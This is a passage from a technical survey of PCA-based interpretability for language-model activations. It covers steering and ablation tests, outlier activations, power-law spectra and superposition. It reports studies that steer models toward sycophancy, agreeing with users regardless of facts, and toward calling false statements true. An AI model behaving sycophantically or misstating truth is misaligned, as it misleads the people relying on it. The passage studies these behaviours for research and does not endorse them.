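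Choosing the property in advance avoids this, as in the study of magnitudes, which required a correlation above 0.80. If a property chosen beforehand is unrelated to the component, a correlation that high across 26 averages would occur about one time in a million. A researcher who names the component only after seeing it can get similar protection by setting aside some roles, predicting their order along the component, and checking the prediction.

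#### Soft weights instead of a cutoff

Someone who wants to change a model's role without changing the topic or language has to decide which components belong to the role. Using all 274 dimensions that the averages span would include a lot of noise. Keeping the first 10 is better, but the tenth component may have hardly more variance than the eleventh, so keeping one entirely and dropping the other seems arbitrary.

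A conceptor, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014 for recurrent networks, gives each component a weight between 0 and 1. If R is the covariance matrix of the role vectors, the conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Along a component with variance λ, this multiplies an activation by λ/(λ + α⁻²). If α⁻² = 1, components with variances of 1.05 and 0.95 get weights of 0.51 and 0.49, where a cutoff at 1 would give them 1 and 0. To transfer a role from activation y to activation x, the researcher replaces x by

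x + C(y − x)

Components with large weights then come mostly from y, and the rest stay close to x.

The user still has to choose the aperture α instead of the rank. Probabilistic PCA effectively fits α to the data. When it reconstructs an activation from its latent variables, it multiplies component i by ‖wᵢ‖²/(‖wᵢ‖² + σ²), which is a conceptor with R = WWᵀ and α⁻² = σ². Bayesian PCA therefore also weights its components softly, after ARD has removed some of them completely.

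Soft weights work less well when there are few vectors and a lot of noise. Among 275 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the 274 nonzero sample variances lie between about 8 and 24 times the true noise variance. If a researcher computes R from the sample and sets α⁻² to the noise variance, all these components get weights of 0.89 to 0.96. Raising α⁻² to the noise edge, the top of that range of variances, lowers the weights to between 0.26 and 0.50, but they still add up to about 104. A hard cutoff at the noise edge would remove all of them. A conceptor is more reasonable when each vector is an average over a thousand answers, because the real differences between roles can then be far larger than the noise.

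## Interventions that test whether the network uses high-variance directions

A component can predict a concept and have a fitting name without affecting what the network does. Activations contain a lot of information that later layers don't use, and neither PCA nor a probe shows which parts they do use. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

### Information that nothing reads

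Suppose the rest of a network depends on an activation x only through its projection r · x on some direction r. If a concept's direction v is perpendicular to r, moving x along v does not change the output, even though a probe may predict the concept perfectly from x.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that a linear classifier could read the value of one of a small, untrained network's inputs from its next-to-last layer with at least 98% accuracy, even though the network had not yet learned to use that input.

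Researchers use two interventions to test for use. Steering adds the direction, and ablation removes it:

x′ = x + αv

x′ = x − (v · x)v

A direction is sufficient to influence a behaviour if steering along it changes the behaviour, and necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour. Both tests need random directions as a control.

### Two features at 60 degrees

The tilt of logistic regression that *The Geometry of Truth* describes is easiest to see with numbers. Let two-dimensional activations follow

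x = yt + gf + ε

where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and t is the truth direction. An unrelated feature g varies along f, which is 60 degrees from t. It has a standard deviation of 3, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

The best linear classifier has the direction Σ⁻¹t, where Σ is the covariance within each class. Here, that direction is proportional to t − 0.49f. It is nearly orthogonal to f, so the unrelated feature barely affects the classifier's output. The table compares this direction with the mean difference and the two principal components. The last column shows how much the unrelated feature changes when shifting activations along each direction raises truth by one unit.

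| Direction | Angle from t | Accuracy | Change in the unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0° | 74% | 0 |
| Best classifier | −29° | 96% | −0.49 |
| First principal component | 57° | 57% | +16.5 |
| Second principal component | −33° | 95% | −0.54 |

The mean difference, t, classifies badly because projections onto it also pick up the unrelated feature, f, but it is the only direction that changes truth alone. PCA never finds t. Its first component nearly follows f, and its second must be orthogonal to the first, which puts it close to the classifier's direction. The second component therefore predicts truth well, but steering along it also changes the unrelated feature, as steering along the classifier's direction does.

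How much the side effect matters depends on the later layers. If they use the classifier's direction to detect truth, a push along that direction changes the truth signal they receive slightly more per unit of length than a push along t, but it also disturbs the other feature.

*The Geometry of Truth* proposes using the mean difference θ for steering and Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, for classifying data like the training set. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so computing the second direction requires regularizing Σ or reducing the dimensions first.

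### Making a model call false statements true

The researchers also tested the paper's directions on real networks. They derived the directions from simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in, and then applied them to statements about the meaning of Spanish words. They prompted the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE, adding the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracting it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones, or labelled true statements FALSE as confidently as it did false ones.

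| Data for the direction | Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-70B, false to true | LLaMA-2-70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
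| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the smaller model, the mean difference steered far better than logistic regression, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, the gap was usually small. PCA was not among the methods, but its close relative CCS did about as well as logistic regression or somewhat better.

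Part of the gap may come from the shifts having different lengths. The researchers scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. If a probe's direction is at an angle φ to the mean difference, its shift is only cos φ times as long as the mean difference. The part of that shift along the mean difference is only cos²φ times as long, or 16% at a cosine of 0.4. Shifts of equal length would have shown whether the probe's direction is really so much worse.

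The last two rows show a limit of steering as a test: a direction can change a model's behaviour without representing the concept it is named after. The data for those rows contained no facts, only texts with a probable or an improbable last word. Probes trained on it classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance, yet steering with the mean difference changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 0.54 to 0.70. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so a push towards "probable" may have had much the same effect as a push towards "true".

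### Classifying, steering and removing "utility"

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a report on a summer 2023 research project, tested PCA by classification, steering and removal. The dataset contains pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, such as forgetting a protective mask when visiting a pet store and forgetting one when visiting a nursing home. The researchers prompted Llama-2-7b-chat to consider the amount of happiness in each scenario, and found this prompt crucial for separating pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones.

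They used about half of 13,700 training examples to find directions and about 4,800 test examples to score them. Logistic regression ordered roughly 83% of the test pairs correctly. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" gave a direction without using any training data, and it ordered about 78% correctly. Random directions ordered about 60% correctly.

To test steering, the researchers gave the model the beginnings of 500 scenarios, pushed its activations both ways along each direction, and let it write 40 tokens. A separate classifier then compared how positive the two continuations were. Most directions worked, including the unsupervised ones, especially in the middle layers. Logistic regression did significantly worse than the other methods in later layers. At layer 15, its direction also had low cosine similarity with all the others, which were mostly similar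 to each other.

The researchers suspect that the probe relied on spurious correlations, meaning properties that help classify this dataset but don't affect later layers. Noise is another possible explanation, because the probe had about 6,850 examples for 4,096 dimensions, and in theory a weakly penalised probe contains a lot of noise when those two numbers are similar.

#### Removal is the stricter test

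To test removal, the researchers projected each direction out of the activations and trained a new classifier on the unused half of the data. If the classifier still succeeded, information about the concept remained. Removing the mean difference direction worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts. PCA on the differences within pairs also did well. Removing the plain PCA or k-means direction had only a small effect, and removing the probe's direction had no visible effect.

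Describing these results again in 2025, members of the project said that probes predict best but cannot be used to steer or ablate, while PCA predicts less well but is still quite good for interventions. Plain PCA worked for steering but not for ablation. The variant that worked for both started from contrast pairs.

A short calculation shows why removal is so demanding. If a direction has cosine c with the true difference between the class means, projecting it out leaves

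√(1 − c²)

of the distance between them. At c = 0.3 this is 95%, and even at c = 0.95 it is 31%. Steering is more forgiving, because a push at c = 0.3 still moves the activation the right way and a larger α can make up for the poor aim.

In the earlier example with 100 labels, 4,096 dimensions and a signal of θ = 10, the mean difference had a squared cosine of 0.20 with the true direction between the classes. Ablating it would leave 89% of the distance between them, so the network's behaviour would probably not change much even if it depended entirely on the concept. With so few examples, an ablation that has little effect is therefore very weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

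Later benchmarks also separate prediction from control. *AxBench* (2025) scores steering separately from detection, using a language model to judge long generated texts. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares five steering methods by their effectiveness and their side effects on other behaviours. These side effects correspond to the last column of the two-feature table.

### Steering sycophancy with 100 components

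More recently, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) steered a model with a whole PCA subspace in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*. They wanted a single setting that could raise or lower the model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts.

The researchers built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, all ending in "Answer: (A)". In one prompt of each pair, option A is a wrong answer that the user has suggested. In the other, A is the answer the model gives when nobody states an opinion, and the user has suggested a different answer. They subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's, centred the 200 differences and ran PCA. They kept 100 components for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 150 for Gemma 2 9B.

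While the model writes, the method subtracts the average difference μ from each activation and splits the rest into a part p inside the subspace and a residual r outside it. It then replaces the activation with

x′ = μ + β²p + βr

At β = 1 nothing changes. Larger values should make the answers more honest and smaller ones more sycophantic.

The table gives the average of the largest changes, in percentage points, over three models and three datasets. The last column shows how consistently honesty rose with the setting, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

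| Method | More honest | Less honest | Less sycophantic | More sycophantic | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 8.2 | 15.5 | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Rotation in a plane | 2.2 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor | 4.0 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 5.0 | +0.46 |
| PCA subspace | 13.5 | 18.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | +0.92 |

The PCA method was best in every column. The pattern also held on two open-ended tasks, with an average correlation of 0.94, though each setting there had only 30 examples.

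#### What the subspace contains

The researchers centred the differences without flipping any signs, which removed the mean difference. The components describe how the 200 pairs differ from one another, and much of that variation may come from the content of the questions. Keeping 100 or 150 of at most 199 dimensions also reduces the rank only slightly.

The subspace held 46% to 61% of the squared length of the activations. A random subspace of the same size would hold 2% to 4%, so PCA had evidently found directions in which activations are large in general. The share was 4 to 8 percentage points higher for honest prompts than for sycophantic ones. Chen and colleagues chose the layer and the rank by how well this share separated the two kinds of prompt. The AUCs were 0.83 to 0.94, measured on the same 200 pairs they had used for PCA.

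The researchers interpreted the ten leading components by multiplying each one by the matrix that converts final activations into token scores. One end corresponded to words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact". The other end corresponded to a mix of words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", and code fragments with no clear connection to sycophancy. The researchers conclude that the subspace contains noise as well as signal, and that the residual compensates for this.

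The evidence for needing the residual is that control broke down without it. With β = 1.8 and no residual, nearly all of Llama's answers on two datasets were neither honest nor sycophantic. But removing the residual deletes about half of the activation, and almost any network would fail after that. None of the reported variants leaves the residual unchanged and scales only the subspace, which would be a more informative test.

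Other details are also reasons for a replication. On one dataset, Qwen's honesty rate without any intervention was 56.9% in the mean-difference runs and 18.1% in the runs with example prompts. This gap is much larger than most of the effects in the table, and may reflect different prompts. Choosing another rank lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.09, even though in Qwen all four candidate ranks separated the prompts almost equally well at the chosen layer. The success may depend heavily on the particular settings.

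### Equal use, unequal variance

Researchers who keep only the leading components hope that a network makes more use of directions with higher variance. To test this, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks on features that matter equally by design. One small network received 32 binary inputs and had to output an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

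*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard feature perfectly, with a separate output for each. In the next-to-last layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. When the researchers kept only the two leading components, the network's output for the easy feature was still perfect, but its output for the hard one was no better than chance. Getting the hard feature right took at least four components. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into later and later components.

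Steering confirmed that the network used both features. Pushing activations along the mean difference for one feature flipped its label on every test example, and changed the other label only when the push was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller push, which makes sense because a feature that shifts activations by ±a adds a² to the variance. A feature with a tenth of the variance therefore shifts activations about a third as far (1/√10). The final layer compensates for this weaker signal with larger weights.

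Several things besides whether the network used a feature affected how much variance the feature took up. Lampinen and colleagues found that features the network learned first took up more variance, as did features present in half the training examples instead of a tenth. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between it and the easy feature but did not close it. A hard feature can also have several internal representations that are not linearly related, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

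The bias sometimes favours features that are harder to learn. Some image networks represented colour, the easiest feature, most strongly, while ResNets most strongly represented shape, the hardest. With the common Adam optimiser, moderate dropout (randomly switching off units in training) produced a slight bias towards hard features. So a researcher cannot simply assume a bias towards easy features and correct for it.

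These networks are small, and their designers forced the features to be equally useful. In ordinary networks, a direction's variance may be a better guide to how much the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of ResNets trained on photographs in which simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones also played a role.

With few activations, a low-variance feature is also the first that PCA fails to detect.

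### A network that squares its input

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* extends this worry to methods that analyse a layer's activations in isolation, such as PCA and sparse autoencoders. It argues that these methods are likely to find features of the activations rather than features the model uses in its computations.

One example in the debate is a tiny network that computes x² from a single number x. Its hidden layer multiplies x by a vector E and sets negative entries to zero, and the network then projects the result onto a vector w. Without offsets, the activations for positive x lie on one ray and those for negative x on another, at right angles because the two rays use different hidden units. The network can then only output something like |x|. Offsets let it bend its output towards x².

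One reader of the post confirmed that PCA finds the plane containing the two rays, but it does not find the direction w. If the rays are equally steep and x is Gaussian, we can work out that the first component measures x and the second measures |x|, with a variance 2.75 times smaller. The output can be computed from the second component alone, because the first adds only the sign of x, which does not affect x², even though it has the most variance.

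This shows that PCA can rank a useless direction first, but not that it usually does. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, its author agreed that the argument is not conclusive.

### The direction of the next word

The final layer of a language model has a vector for every token and scores each token by the dot product of its vector with the activation. In 2026, a researcher studied 18 language models and measured the angle between the main axes of variance and the vector of the token each model was about to produce. Averaged over layers, the angle was between 84 and 87 degrees.

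Variance may still be related to the prediction despite these angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are about 89.3 degrees apart on average, so if the reported angles refer to single axes, their cosines are four to eight times larger than chance would give. A small cosine can also matter when the variance is large, because an axis with variance λ at cosine c to the token's direction adds c²λ to the variance of the token's score. An axis with 1,000 times the average variance and a cosine of 0.1 therefore adds ten times as much as an axis of average variance that points exactly in the token's direction.

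An intervention from the same study supports this. In ten models, the researcher removed the prediction direction and then, at every step, scrambled the activation within the few remaining directions with the most variance. This changed the first token 64% of the time. Scrambling the next band of directions took five or six tokens on average to change the text, and scrambling a dozen random directions took about 23.

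Networks therefore use high-variance directions. But the comparison exaggerates how much, because scrambling moves the activation further along directions where it varies more. A fair test of importance per unit of length would use changes of equal size. In such a test, the hard feature in the small network was more important than the easy one.

### What gradients can add

Variance does not show how strongly the later layers respond to a direction, but gradients do. Let g be the gradient of some output, such as the score of an answer, with respect to the activation. A small step α along v changes that output by about α(g · v). A direction's influence on the output can then be measured by

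λ × E[(g · v)²]

where λ is the variance along v and E averages over inputs. For the two features that Lampinen and colleagues trained, λ is ten times smaller for the hard one. If its output weight is √10 times larger, the squared gradient is ten times larger and the two influences come out equal, as they should.

A reader pointed out that PCA on the squaring network's gradients recovers w exactly, because every gradient is a multiple of w. A single example is enough. In a deep network, the gradient's direction changes from one input to the next, so 100 examples again give at most 100 dimensions.

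Using gradients gives up much of what makes PCA attractive. The researcher has to choose an output first, and the directions depend on that choice, so the method is no longer an open-ended search for structure. Every example also needs a backward pass through the network. Gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and they shrink toward zero as the model becomes certain. The gradient of a yes-or-no probability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

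There is also no ready-made way to choose the rank. Bayesian PCA scores how well a few directions explain the activations, but the score doesn't measure their effect on outputs. One could stretch the activations along influential directions before fitting the model, but its assumption of equal noise in every direction would then have to hold in the stretched coordinates.

Other methods account for downstream effects during training. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and end-to-end sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries that preserve the whole model's output. A researcher who had tried training dictionaries with gradient-based scores called the process painful and very sensitive to its settings. The post's defenders add that anyone who needs the model's computations to find its features concedes that activations alone are not enough.

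With few examples, it is easier to use PCA to pick perhaps 20 directions, then steer along each one and compare the effects with those of equally long pushes in random directions. This keeps PCA simple and tests separately whether the network uses the directions, but it cannot recover a feature that PCA left out.

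## Measurements of whether activations fit the model behind Bayesian PCA

Probabilistic PCA assumes that activations are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, with a few high-variance directions and equal noise in all the others. The detection thresholds and rank rules in the earlier sections depend on these assumptions. Several groups have measured how language-model activations behave, mostly for other purposes. None of them appears to have fitted Bayesian PCA, so we calculated the effects on its rank reported below from the formulas derived earlier.

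### A few enormous activations

Gaussian data almost never contains extreme outliers, but language model activations routinely do. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, of the roughly 40,000 activations a layer of LLaMA2-7B produces for a short sentence, at most four were far larger than the rest, often by several orders of magnitude. According to *House of Cards* (2024), these values occur in the same few coordinates, and only at the first token or at delimiters, depending on the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the feed-forward network of one layer. Together with the normalisation step before it, this network makes the affected token's vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.

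One such token can determine the first principal component. For example, 100 activations of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, each have a length of about √4,096 = 64. If one of them is stretched to length R, the variance along its direction becomes about 0.0099R², which is R²/100 minus a small correction for the shift in the mean.

| Length of the stretched activation, relative to the others | Variance along its direction | Share of total variance |
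|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 162 | 4% |
| 3 times | 365 | 8% |
| 10 times | 4,055 | 50% |
| 100 times | 405,504 | 99% |

The largest eigenvalue of the noise is about 55, so a single activation of twice the usual length becomes the first component. At three times the usual length, it also passes Bishop's ARD threshold of 166. Bayesian PCA would then return a rank of one, and the component would describe only that token.

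Real activations resemble the bottom rows of the table. In the middle layers that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured, the first component held from 70% (Gemma-2-9B) to 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance. In Pythia-160M, its share rose from 5% at the embedding to 93% in layers 3 to 5, then fell to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the network, its share stayed at about 5% or less, so training creates this dominant component.

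The first component contains very little information about the text. As a predictor of token frequency in Pythia-1.4B, it scored 0.002, while the rest of the activation scored 0.926. Yet deleting the component while Llama-3.1-8B was running raised the model's loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with its average value at the same position brought the loss back to 2.60. The model apparently needs a nearly constant signal there, which helps create attention sinks, tokens that other tokens attend to by default. An ablation test would therefore show that this direction is necessary, even though it is useless for finding a concept.

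The first component's share of the variance also depends on how long the pieces of text are. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the share was 88% for pieces of 128 tokens, 67% for 512 and 33% for 2,049. If every piece contains about the same number of outliers, making the pieces four times as long should divide the ratio of the first component's variance to the rest by four. The measured ratios of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.5 fit this prediction well.

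#### Removing or shrinking the outliers

The simplest fix is to leave out the first token of each text and any special tokens that mark where a text begins or ends. This works for some models but not others. The table gives the first component's share of the variance for pieces of 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
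| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Removing activations by length is more reliable. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, removing activations longer than ten times the median length eliminated 0.8% of them and lowered the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cutoff still needs checking, because at layer 30 a cutoff of ten times the median lowered the share from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed nothing.

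Another option is to scale every activation to length one before PCA, as *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) does for six language models. Liu and Han do the same before ICA. This solves the problem of a single outlier. But massive activations are large in the same few coordinates, so they point in roughly the same direction. If five of the 100 activations in our example pointed the same way, the variance along their direction would be about 0.05 × 0.95 × 64² = 195 even after rescaling, so they would still produce the first component.

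A robust version of probabilistic PCA replaces the Gaussian with Student's t distribution, which expects occasional extreme values. If m is an activation's squared length in units of the noise variance, its weight in the fit is

(ν + d)/(ν + m)

where a small ν means heavy tails. With d = 4,096, an ordinary activation has a weight of about 1, and one that is ten times as long has a weight of about 0.01. Its weighted squared length is therefore the same as that of any other activation. In so many dimensions, the robust version does almost the same thing as rescaling, and it has the same weakness when the outliers agree on a direction.

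The remaining values may not be Gaussian either. An independent analysis of six small GPT-2 and Pythia models found that their activation values follow distributions with tails at least as heavy as the logistic distribution's. But it pooled all the coordinates of a layer, and pooling Gaussian coordinates with unequal variances would also produce heavy tails. In four of the models, the most extreme values alone predicted the subject and style of a sentence slightly better than all the values did. This is a reason to remove only the outlier tokens and keep large values in ordinary tokens.

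### Variances that fade without a gap

With the outliers removed, the first component accounts for 3% to 15% of the variance in most of the models above. With equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, each direction would account for about 0.02%. The noise is clearly not equal, but the Bayesian PCA model would still be useful if the variances fell sharply after the first few components.

They usually seem to fall gradually. A common description is a power law, which *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) writes as

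λₖ ∝ k^(−α)

for the k-th largest variance. *More Than Efficiency* (2026) tested this on the text embeddings of Sentence-T5 and found a good fit across datasets, though these are summaries of whole texts and not activations at single tokens. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for the activations inside feed-forward networks. It describes a sharp change near α = 1.2, with at least half the components needed to explain 80% of the variance below this value and fewer than 10% above it. The change looks more gradual when we calculate it for an exact power law in 2,048 dimensions. Explaining 80% takes about 850 components at α = 0.8, 400 at α = 1 and 100 at α = 1.2.

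This pattern may come from language itself, in which some words and topics are very common and the rest become rarer without any clear break. Using assumptions about how embeddings relate to tokens, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives that the variances of the embeddings inherit the power law of token frequencies. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, prove that a layer with random weights and a polynomial nonlinearity preserves the exponent, apart from logarithmic factors. Their theorem doesn't cover trained layers, but *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the average squared activity of features in trained SAEs also fell roughly as a power law. The exponent was between 1.03 and 1.27, except for the rarest features, where the activity fell faster.

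#### What the chosen rank then measures

Without a gap there is no true rank to find. Suppose the variances are proportional to 1/k in 4,096 dimensions. Bayesian PCA treats everything it discards as equal noise and keeps a component only if it passes the ARD threshold. We can solve for the largest rank at which every kept component passes:

| Number of independent activations | Approximate rank |
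|---|---|
| 100 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 700 |
| 100,000 | 2,400 |

The network is the same in every row. The figures are rough because the discarded variances aren't really equal, but they grow with sample size, as Bishop saw in ten dimensions. A rank of 4 from 100 activations therefore means that 100 activations can support about four components, not that the layer has four important directions.

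Some researchers count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance instead of looking for a gap. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses 98% and interprets a low count after training as consistent with the network representing separate factors of its data in their own dimensions. *DOTResize* (2025) uses 99% and finds much smaller counts in the early layers of Mistral-7B than in those of Llama-3.1-8B, which it attributes to a less distributed signal in Mistral. Differences in outliers could produce the same pattern. With outliers included, the 99% rule gives a count of 1 in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, it would give about 3,750 in 4,096 dimensions if the kth component's variance were proportional to 1/k.

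A better null model than flat noise would help. Fleig (2026), in *Spectral theory of large data with power-law latent features*, calculates the sample eigenvalues expected from data containing only a power-law hierarchy of latent variances plus equal noise. Even such data produces isolated large eigenvalues above the bulk, which a researcher comparing against flat noise would count as special directions. Fleig proposes looking for departures from the power-law prediction instead. Fleig has tested the theory only on simulated data so far, and a researcher would have to estimate the exponent and the noise level before using it.

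Factor analysis, which gives each coordinate its own noise variance, is a more established remedy, but it can't describe activations with a small number of factors when their variance follows a power law over thousands of directions that mix coordinates. A researcher with few labels may do better to set the rank at a number the labels can support, such as 10 or 20, and report how the result changes with that choice.

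### Tokens from the same text

All the formulas so far take n to be the number of independent activations, but tokens from the same text are not independent. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that the statistical dependence between two tokens falls with the distance between them, as a power law in simple children's stories and as two successive power laws in Wikipedia text. Power laws decline slowly, so even distant tokens remain somewhat dependent.

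Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in time*, studied this dependence in activations and found that correlations depend on context, that the statistics change over the course of a text (non-stationarity), and that activations occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. A 2025 preprint of the same work reports strong correlations between activations and their recent context. Lubana and colleagues criticize SAEs for implicitly treating concepts at successive tokens as independent, but probabilistic PCA makes the same assumption about its latent variables. If dimensionality grows with position, the chosen rank will also depend on whether the researcher takes activations from the beginning or the end of the texts.

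The damage differs between directions. For Gaussian data, the effective number of examples for estimating the variance along a direction is

n / (1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ²)

where ρₖ is the correlation between projections k tokens apart. In a preliminary experiment on 5,000 web documents, an independent researcher measured how quickly projections lose this correlation in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most single principal components lost it after one token. But there was also a subspace of 31 dimensions in which a typical direction took 25 tokens, and shuffling the tokens destroyed this persistence. If the correlation falls exponentially over 25 tokens, then 100,000 tokens are worth only about 4,000 independent ones along such a direction. The slow directions seemed to track properties such as register and formatting. A concept like deception, which may last for a whole passage, could plausibly be slow too.

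Dependence between tokens can also inflate the estimated rank. For example, 200 texts of 500 tokens each might give activations in 4,096 dimensions that contain no concept, only noise with equal variance in every direction. Suppose 90% of that variance is new at every token and 10% is constant within a text. The constant part has been sampled only 200 times, so after centring it adds variance along just 199 directions, where the sample eigenvalues are about 2.1 to 4.0. A user who enters the token count, n = 100,000, would get an ARD threshold of about 1.35. Bayesian PCA would therefore keep all 199 components, each a mixture of the noise that was constant within individual texts.

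To avoid this, the researcher can take one activation from each text, either at a fixed position or as an average over the tokens. If she needs more tokens, she can use the number of texts as a cautious value of n, and she should keep all the tokens from a text together in either the training set or the test set. Lubana and colleagues build the dependence between tokens into their temporal SAE, which splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the context and a part that is new. It separated slow, abstract information from fast-changing information, and it identified event boundaries that ordinary SAEs handled badly. Extending Bayesian PCA in the same way would need a prior that links the latent variables of neighbouring tokens.

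### Waves that are not in the data

PCA can return wave-shaped components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn (2023) called these phantom oscillations. According to the summary of his result in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), they can come from noise, smoothness over time or space, or small shifts between observations. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance.

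*Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) explains one important case. If the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, the symmetry of the covariance matrix makes its eigenvectors Fourier waves, whatever process generated the data.

A random walk shows how this could mislead someone who studies a network layer by layer. Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives. Suppose the updates are independent random vectors in a space with many more dimensions than there are layers. If we run PCA on the activations of all the layers, the score on component k at relative depth t, which runs from 0 to 1, is proportional to

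cos(πkt)

The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. A plot of the first two scores is a smooth parabola with the layers in order, even though every step was random.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) applied PCA to activations pooled from many prompts and all layers, which gave smooth, coherent curves ordered by depth. The accumulation of updates from layer to layer could produce similar curves on its own if the updates had a large part in common across prompts, so the ordering is weak evidence of anything else about the model.

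The right control is data that is equally smooth but has no other structure, such as a random walk with steps the same size as the real updates. Shuffling the layers would be too easy a comparison because it also destroys the smoothness. *From Neurons to Neutrons* made a related argument for small networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei. The components it found included a split between even and odd numbers of protons, which smoothness alone probably wouldn't produce.

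### More concepts than dimensions

Bayesian PCA can return at most d − 1 components from d-dimensional activations, but many researchers believe the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks store far more than d concepts in d dimensions. The directions for that many concepts can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with each other, but the interference stays small if only a few concepts are active at a time.

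In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts when at most k are active at once. If a linear probe has to recover every concept with small error, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and the minimum is smaller only by logarithmic factors. For a fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A nonlinear decoder reduces the requirement to about k log(m/k), so doubling k roughly doubles the dimensions needed, whereas with linear probes it roughly quadruples them.

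In this analysis, each concept has two vectors, one that writes it into the activation and one that reads it out. A concept's reading vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the other concepts' writing vectors, but the writing vectors can be strongly correlated with each other. PCA instead uses the same vector for writing and reading, and makes all of its vectors orthogonal.

The smallest example has three independent concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and equal variances. Their combined variance is the same in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. At least one of the two orthogonal axes it returns will always respond to all three concepts.

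In a large layer, superposed concepts can look like noise. If 65,536 concepts with equal variances lie along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the true variances of the principal axes fall between 0.56 and 1.56 times their average, according to random matrix theory. With 1,000 activations, the ARD rule requires a sample eigenvalue of about 18 times the noise. No eigenvalue here would come close to that, so Bayesian PCA would return a rank of zero.

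Even when PCA finds the right subspace, its axes may not be the only meaningful ones. In one thought experiment, a model stores 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of attributes such as size and furriness. Some later parts of the network look up facts about elephants, while others respond to the size of any object, such as an elephant or a house. Bayesian PCA might correctly find 50 dimensions, but there is no single set of axes for it to recover, because the network uses both the 1,000 animal directions and the 50 attribute directions.

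When activations don't fit the model behind Bayesian PCA, the usual alternative is an SAE, if one trained on enough text is available. ICA and mixtures of local models relax other parts of the model's assumption.

### Circles and curves

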